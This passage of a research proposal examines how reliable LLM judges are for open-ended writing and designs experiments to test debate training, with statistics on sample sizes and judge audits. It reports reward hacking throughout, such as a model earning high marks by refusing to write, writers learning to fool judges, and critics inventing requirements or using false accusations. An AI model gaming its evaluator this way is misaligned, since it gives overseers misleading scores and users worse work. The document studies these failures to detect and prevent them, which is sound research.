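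*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tried to remove the easy cues by using pairs without factual errors or large differences in length, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9% on them. Chen's creative-writing pairs are a sample of this data set, so the two results aren't independent. The paper reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring, but only one of the three scored that high, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. Judges did better on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of story comparisons from Reddit. The best general-purpose model agreed with people 73% of the time, and reward models trained on such comparisons reached 78%.

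Models may also favour prose that resembles their own. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) found that LLM judges did particularly badly when one text was by a person and the other by a model. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. This suggests that judges favour AI prose in general, but doesn't establish that they favour prose from their own model family over that of other models. The distinction matters for debate training, where the debaters and the judge often come from the same family. A reward model trained on professional writers' edits reached 74% on the same benchmark, so models can learn some of what experts value.

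In professional documents, a model judge may assess style well but miss faults of substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o's marks were similar to a Polish legal examining committee's on style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee identified. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an LLM judge's scores for patent drafts had a correlation of 0.72 with a patent attorney's overall, but only 0.10 on the strength of the claims.

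Model judges can do well when the question is narrow. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined whether replies to people in distress soothed them, offered a new perspective or endorsed their view. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with clinically trained experts on all three, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most of the judges in these studies are also older than the best models available in late 2026, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

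### When readers disagree

A model judge can't agree with every reader if readers disagree with one another. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of short literary excerpts imitating the same famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing agreed moderately about quality (a kappa of 0.41), while college-educated general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

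When the models worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly favoured the human excerpts, while the general readers favoured the AI ones. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. A judge of prompted writing that matched one group would often contradict the other, so developers have to decide whose taste they want before they can say whether a judge is accurate. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also finds distinct types of reader, including a group of mostly lay readers who value accessible, varied language.

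Reader agreement sets a limit on how often any judge can match an individual reader. Suppose a share q of readers prefer the more popular text in a pair. A perfect judge always picks that text, so it matches a random reader with probability q. Two random readers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If each text is equally likely to win, the best possible match rate works out at no more than

(1 + √kappa) / 2

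The limit on how often a judge can match individual experts is 64% for a kappa of 0.08 and 82% for a kappa of 0.41. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared AI-written research reports agreed with one another 58% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.16 and a limit of 70%. The LLM judge matched individual experts 68% of the time. These figures are imprecise because the experts compared only ten pairs of reports, but the judge may have been nearly as good as possible.

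Readers agree more than this in some studies. In *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts who scored texts from nine models reached a kappa of 0.71. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time and with the judge 89.9%, averaged over measures of quality and diversity. The three annotators in *CreativeInstruct* (2026) agreed well on creativity (0.72) but slightly less than they would by chance on quality (−0.17), though they shared only 14 prompts. Agreement probably depends on how different the texts are and how precisely the researchers word the question.

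Random disagreement is less harmful in training than a consistent bias. Over thousands of comparisons, random errors mostly cancel out, so a weak shared preference can still guide the model. But if a judge always favours the same trick, the model learns to use it.

### Whether a critic would help

Several of these failures seem correctable by an opposing critic. A critic could have told Qwen3-Max that the 12,000-token response it was scoring barely mentioned orientation, or told gpt-oss-120b that the user had asked for an essay and received none. The judge could have confirmed either point by checking the request and the response. A critic with legal knowledge might also have shown GPT-4o the weaknesses that the Polish committee found.

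In experiments by Kim and colleagues, criticism of a particular draft improved it more than generic advice did, so critics can find real faults in prose. Debate delayed reward hacking in DeepMind's maths experiments. Zhou describes debate as a complementary way to expose convincing errors, but didn't test it.

The argument against using a critic is that judges readily accepted claims they could have checked. GPT-4.1 could see the user's request, yet it treated requirements from the second Llama model's output as part of that request. A critic could mislead a judge in the same way. Suppose Alice writes a good cover letter, and Bob objects that it doesn't state her salary expectations, which the employer never asked for. If the judge accepts this invented requirement, it will mark the letter down, and training will reward Bob for inventing requirements.

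Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of the problems by itself but still accepted most wrong answers when it saw them first, so a judge that can check a claim won't necessarily do so. Critics in the maths debates had already learned to exploit this with bluster and false accusations. Letting Alice reply might help, since she could point out that the employer never mentioned salary.

No study has yet compared a judge of prose with and without a trained opponent, so the balance between these effects is unknown. The evidence that a critic helps mostly concerns faults that a judge can confirm in the text, such as a missing answer. On questions of taste, the general readers' kappa of 0.08 suggests that there is often no settled verdict for a critic to defend. The judge would then probably respond to whichever debater argued better. Setting the criteria before the judge reads either side, with a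 rubric like Zhou's, would at least stop the debaters from inventing them.

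## How to test debate training on open-ended output

Testing whether debate training helps with open-ended text will take two experiments, one on model transfer from maths to writing and one on method transfer. Open models with about 8 billion parameters are large enough for both. The hard part is making sure that debate is the only difference between the models being compared.

### Training on maths and testing on writing

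The model-transfer experiment starts from one model that already follows instructions, because almost any successful maths training can teach a freshly pretrained model to answer requests properly. Five copies train on the same 10,000 competition problems, each with a different way of assigning reward. The starting model can already solve about half of these problems.

| Training | Reward for an attempt |
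| --- | --- |
| Consensus debate | 1 if it matches the most common answer after three copies answer, read one another's solutions and answer again |
| Majority vote | 1 if it matches the most common of six separate answers |
| Judged debate | Alice's share of eight judge votes, after Bob's critique of up to 100 words |
| Single-player baseline | Alice's share of eight judge votes, with no critique |
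| Verifiable reward | 1 if it matches the answer key |

All five copies learn by GRPO, with the same number of attempts at each problem and no bonus for short answers. The token limit should be high enough for the untrained model to finish nearly every answer. Otherwise, some of the gains will come from learning to finish within the limit.

Researchers can isolate the effect of discussion by comparing a model trained on labels from consensus debate with one trained on labels from a majority vote. A frozen copy of the original model should produce both sets of labels before training begins, and the training prompts should contain only the problem, without other copies' solutions. Researchers should also count how often the two sets of labels differ. If they agree on 95% of the problems, the two models will receive almost the same training, and any difference in their writing will probably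 be too small to detect.

Judged debate should also be compared with the single-player baseline, but a fair comparison is harder because Kenton and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for debate. The baseline should use the same lower rate, and researchers should report its results twice, first when Alice has had as many updates as in the debate and again when the baseline has used as much computing time. The prompts also have to match. DeepMind's prompt warns Alice that an opponent will scrutinise her solution for any error, however subtle. The single-player Alice should receive the same warning, because it might make her more careful even without an opponent.

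A further run should train Bob as a separate model, to distinguish the effects of learning to withstand criticism from those of learning to give it. If only Bob's model becomes emphatic or quarrelsome with users, the critic's role is the likely cause.

After training, every model answers ordinary requests in a single pass, with no mention of Alice, Bob or a judge. The untrained model answers them too, but comparing the trained models with it can't isolate the effect of debate. The copy trained on the answer key shows how much any good maths training changes the model's writing. Researchers should also confirm that each copy has improved on new maths problems, since otherwise there is nothing to transfer.

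### Training on the writing itself

In the method-transfer experiment, the same starting model trains on requests for open-ended text, and an LLM judge provides the reward in four ways:

- The judge scores the text alone.
- The judge lists the text's faults in up to 100 words, then scores it.
- The judge reads a critique of up to 100 words from a frozen critic, then scores the text.
- The judge reads a critique of the same length from a critic that trains against the writer, then scores the text.

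Comparing the trained critic with the judge that lists faults for itself isolates the effect of debate. If the only baseline were a judge that scores the text without listing faults, any gain might come from making the judge think for longer. Comparing the trained critic with the frozen one shows whether the critic has to be trained, since earlier results on maths and programming conflict on this point.

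A yes-or-no vote suits a maths answer, but most competent essays would get eight votes out of eight, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues, whose small Llama model learned to win high marks by refusing to write, used a finer reward. Their judge gave scores from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each:

s = sum of x · P(x) over the scores x from 0 to 9

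If the judge gives a 50% chance to a score of 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, the expected score s is 6.7. The writer's reward is s/9, or 0.74, and the critic gets the remaining 0.26. Comparing texts in pairs would also give a fine-grained reward, but it made training take about six times as long in Liu's experiments.

Researchers should write the judging criteria before training and show the judge the user's request separately from the response, so that neither the writer nor the critic can add requirements. The critic should have to quote the passage it objects to, and a program can check that the quotation is accurate. If the fault is an omission, the critic could quote the part of the request or source that the writer ignored.

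Each request should state a length, such as 400 words, and a response more than 10% over or under should receive no reward. Otherwise, the critic might push the writer towards longer answers. The final tests should include some requests with no stated length, to show how the model behaves without a target. As in the maths experiment, the versions that need less computing time should continue training until they have used as much as the trained critic's version.

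Each type of task needs its own training runs, because a judge that rewards the wrong things in stories could also spoil the summaries. Liu and colleagues used 64 A100 processors for about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours, to train one model for 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge. Testing four kinds of reward on four tasks, with five repetitions each, would take 80 such runs, or about 614,000 processor-hours, plus the critic's computing time. A sensible first stage would cover only summaries and stories, and only the trained critic and the fault-listing judge, which would take 20 runs and about 154,000 processor-hours.

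### Four tasks, from checkable to open

Both experiments can use the same four tasks. Long factual answers are the most checkable, and biographies work well because evaluators can split them into claims and look each one up. They should report the number of correct and incorrect claims, as well as the share that is correct. *RLAC*, which trained a biography writer against a critic, shows why. These are its averages for eight-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

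| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

The frozen critic did slightly better when judged by the share alone. But the writer trained against it had learned to write less, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training. The checker used for the final scores should also differ from any used in training, and people should verify a sample of its decisions.

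Researchers can test summarization by planting errors in draft summaries. They would take 300 reports, prepare an accurate summary of each, and alter three details in half of the summaries, for example by changing a figure, swapping two names, or turning a correlation into a cause. The trained model would receive each report with its draft summary and return a corrected version. Researchers would score it on the share of planted errors it removes and the number of accurate statements it spoils. The unaltered drafts are essential because a model that has learned to criticize everything would change those too. The model should also write some summaries from scratch so that readers can judge whether it includes the right points.

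Before training on summaries, researchers can also use the altered drafts for the preliminary test of the critic and judge that Elasky and colleagues recommend. If either fails, researchers can skip the training run.

Testing dialogue requires a user with a goal. A model from another family can play this user, following a script that reveals information at fixed turns. For example, the user wants to plan a weekend for her visiting parents. She gives a budget of £300 in her first message, mentions in the third that her father can't climb stairs, and changes the date in the fifth. In the seventh, she wrongly insists that the model quoted a lower hotel price earlier. Evaluators record whether the final plan meets the goal, how many of her conditions it respects, and how often the model contradicts itself.

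The test includes a false complaint because debate training might affect how a model responds to challenges. A model trained on consensus might give in to any confident objection, and one that has played Bob might dispute everything. About 200 such eight-turn conversations would match the multi-turn part of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies bias in model judges of medical answers. People should play the user in perhaps 50 of them, since a scripted user is more predictable than a real one.

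Stories are the most open-ended task. Readers choose between two 500-word stories written for the same prompt. Each model should also write ten stories for each of 50 prompts, to show whether training has made it repeat itself. Similarity scores tend to exaggerate sameness, so it is better for people to record how each story ends and group the endings. If pᵢ is the share of stories with ending i, the effective number of endings is

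1 / (sum of pᵢ²)

Suppose that before training the ten stories split 6, 2, 1 and 1 among four endings. The squared shares sum to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and 1/0.42 gives about 2.4 effective endings. If nine of the ten stories end the same way after training, the figure falls to 1.2. Readers who see one story at a time would not notice this loss of variety.

### Comparing texts fairly

The main measure for dialogue and stories should be which of two anonymous texts people prefer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small check that would serve as a template. Three people and four model judges compared a trained and an untrained model's responses to 150 prompts, 50 each from Arena-Hard, Creative Writing and WritingBench. The people did not know which model had written which response. The paper reports the majority choices of the people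 and the model judges separately, so readers can see any disagreement between the two groups. For stories, researchers also need to decide in advance whether the human judges will be trained writers or general readers.

Model judges can compare far more texts than people can. There should be at least three, all from different model families than the writer, the critic and the training judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses a simple test for favouritism, in which eight models answer the same 620 questions and each model then ranks all eight answers. If a model ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do, its verdicts on related models' answers are suspect.

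Judges' scores also need an adjustment for length, even when requests specify one. A standard way is to fit

log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = a + b · (length of A − length of B)

and use a to work out how often A would win if the texts were equally long. Suppose A's stories are 50 words longer on average and win 60% of comparisons, which gives log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the left-hand side, length accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. Researchers should publish both figures, because extra length is sometimes an improvement.

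It helps to test the evaluation before using it on the trained models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If either wins significantly more than half the time, something is wrong with the procedure. The opposite check is to damage some texts deliberately, for instance by moving a story's ending to the middle, and see whether judges prefer the undamaged versions. If they don't, they can't be relied on to detect subtler differences.

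### How many comparisons and how many runs

Suppose readers prefer the debate-trained model's stories 55% of the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of comparisons needed to tell such a preference from an even split:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance from 50%. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often they want to detect a real effect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection (the test's power), z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. With δ = 0.05, the result is

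n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) ≈ 785

A slightly more exact version gives 783, and raising the chance of detection to 90% takes 1,051 comparisons. By the same formula, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, with its 150 pairs, could reliably detect only a preference of about 61% or more, which is a large effect for a change in training method.

The figure of 785 assumes that every comparison is independent and has a winner. If readers call a tie 20% of the time, the researchers need about 980 comparisons to end up with 785 choices. Repeated prompts raise the number further, because one prompt may happen to suit one of the models. If m readers judge the same pair of texts for each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between their choices, the total has to grow by a factor of

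1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five readers per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and the total is about 1,100 comparisons on 220 prompts. With ρ = 0.3, the total rises to about 1,730 comparisons on 345 prompts. Lee found that such correlation made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter their own requests, because prompts there rarely repeat, but it can easily matter in a planned experiment. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that ignoring that some questions were related made the margin of error on one reading test a third of its correct size.

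A fixed budget is therefore best spent on many prompts with one reader each, plus perhaps 100 pairs that three people read, to measure how much readers agree. Comparing two 500-word stories might take five minutes, so 980 comparisons would take about 80 hours.

A small pilot is a risky basis for planning a study of a small effect. Lee suggests using 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate δ and then planning the full study from that estimate. In one of Lee's examples, a pilot of 50 comparisons gives a win rate of 56%, which leads to a target of 731 comparisons for the full study. But the margin of error on 50 comparisons is about 14 points either way, so the true rate could be 50% or 65%. It is safer to decide beforehand how large an effect would be worth having, and to use the pilot to measure how often readers judge a comparison a tie and how long they take.

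Testing many pairs of models also produces false alarms. The maths experiment has 15 pairs among its five trained copies and the untrained model, which makes 60 tests over four tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every pair, including those that researchers might prefer not to report. The correction sets a stricter threshold for each test, which requires reading more outputs. If the researchers name in advance the two pairs that isolate debate, they have eight main tests over the four tasks. Under the simplest correction, each test then needs nearly 1,300 comparisons of outputs, up from 785 without correction.

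More readers can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose debate wins 58%, 55%, 49% and 54% of comparisons in four pairs of runs that differ from each other only in their random seeds, with 785 comparisons per pair. The average is 54%. If we treat all 3,140 comparisons as independent, the margin of error is under 2 points and debate seems to win. But another pair of runs could easily come out differently. The spread of the four results gives a margin of about 6 points, so the true average could be below 50%. Kenton and colleagues ran debate four times, but three of those runs had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt, so they don't show how much results vary by chance alone. Five seeds for each main version would be a reasonable minimum.

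Researchers also have to decide when to measure, since stories have no answer key to identify the best point in training. If they saved a model every 100 steps, collected 785 comparisons for each of the 12 versions, and reported the highest score, that score would be about 3 points too high by chance, even if all 12 were equally good. The main result should therefore come from the final model, at a step count fixed in advance, and the report should also show scores from throughout training.

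Runs also need to be long enough for reward hacking to appear. Liu's 1,200 steps were enough, so that is a sensible length. Two simple checks can help during training. The first is the length of the judge's written assessments. In DeepMind's single-player runs, these shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as Alice learned to persuade the judge, so a sudden shortening is a warning. The second is to have each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, as DeepMind did. When newer versions stop winning more often, the players have probably stopped improving.

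### A stronger judge in place of an answer key

Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger held-out judge as a proxy for the truth. This would make evaluation cheaper, and the judge could score every saved model on thousands of prompts. Because the writing model never trains on this judge's verdicts, the judge should also detect tricks that work only on the training judge.

In Liu's experiments, the refusal trick fooled gpt-oss-120b when the training judges had learned to imitate that model's reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b exposed the reward hacking when they had learned to reason from its scores alone. This suggests that a held-out judge's independence matters as much as its strength. The tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, but it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have done better. Similarly, a larger Gemini model would be a poor check on DeepMind's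 training with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, because the two may share weaknesses.

A held-out judge also has to be kept out of model selection. If researchers use its scores to choose the learning rate, the critic's word limit or the best point in training, they are selecting for high scores from that judge. A second judge, used only once at the end, would reduce this problem.

To audit the judge, people should compare a random sample of the same pairs, drawn separately for each task and each stage of training. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe how to combine the two sets of verdicts. The simplest method is

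estimated human win rate = judge's win rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict)

where a verdict is 1 if debate's text wins and 0 if it loses, and the average covers only the pairs that people also compared. If the judge prefers debate's stories 65% of the time, and in the sample it does so 15 points more often than people, the estimate is 50%.

An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates once and correct all its later scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

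θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the judge's win rate for debate. When people prefer debate's text, the judge agrees with them at a rate q₁, and when people prefer the other text, it agrees at a rate q₀. The correction works as long as those rates stay the same, but training against a judge can change them.

Suppose both rates start at 0.8, but by the end of training debate's writer has learned to fool the judge, and q₀ has dropped to 0.5. If people are evenly split, the true win rate is 50%, but the judge's win rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. Correcting with the original rates gives (0.65 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 75%, which is even further from 50%. The audit therefore needs new human ratings at each stage the researchers want to draw a conclusion about.

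Model judges can reduce how much people have to read, but only if they usually agree with people. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. The table applies their formula to the earlier example, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge, a nearly even contest, and errors equally common in both directions.

| How often the judge agrees with a reader (%) | Human comparisons needed |
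| --- | --- |
| No judge | 785 |
| 58 | 765 |
| 70 | 659 |
| 80 | 502 |
| 90 | 283 |

The second row uses model judges' average agreement on creative writing in an earlier test. At that level, even millions of model verdicts would save only 20 human comparisons. DeepMind's proposal is therefore promising for factual answers and planted errors, where a strong judge can check the text against a source. For stories, a held-out judge could help researchers notice sudden changes during training, but it couldn't replace human readers.

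The random sample may also miss a rare trick. Someone should read the 50 highest-scoring outputs from each saved model, and those the judges disagree on most. These outputs should not count toward the estimated win rate because they are not a random sample.

### What each result would show

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Researchers need about 860 independent comparisons with no ties to have an 80% chance of showing that two models are equally good to within 5 points. They should fix the 5-point limit in advance. The table assumes that they have met these requirements and that results hold across seeds.

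| Training tasks | Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | All five trained models write better than the untrained one, by similar amounts | Maths training transfers to writing, and debate adds nothing |
| Maths | Consensus debate beats the majority vote on writing | Labels from discussion teach something useful beyond maths |
| Maths | Judged debate and the single-player baseline both beat the verifiable reward by similar amounts | The judge's preferences improve writing, with no need for an opponent |
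| Maths | Judged debate beats the single-player baseline on planted errors and dialogue | Model transfer from judged debate, probably through more careful checking |
| Maths | The model becomes quarrelsome only if it has also played Bob | The critic's habits carry over, so Bob should be a separate model |
| Writing | The trained critic improves facts but not style | Method transfer for faults that a judge can confirm, but not for matters of taste |
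| Writing | The trained critic beats the fault-listing judge on human ratings of stories | Method transfer to the most open-ended tasks, the strongest result for debate |
| Writing | Frozen and trained critics help equally | Criticism helps, but training an opponent is unnecessary |
| Writing | Judges' scores rise while human ratings stay flat | Reward hacking, even if the judges took no part in training |
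| Writing | Human ratings rise but the effective number of endings falls | Better individual stories at the cost of variety |
| Writing | All versions peak at the same level, but only the trained critic's writer stays there | Debate makes training safer to run without an answer key, but doesn't raise the best quality |
| Either | Debate and its control are equal to within 5 points | Debate has no effect large enough to matter on that task, at that model size |
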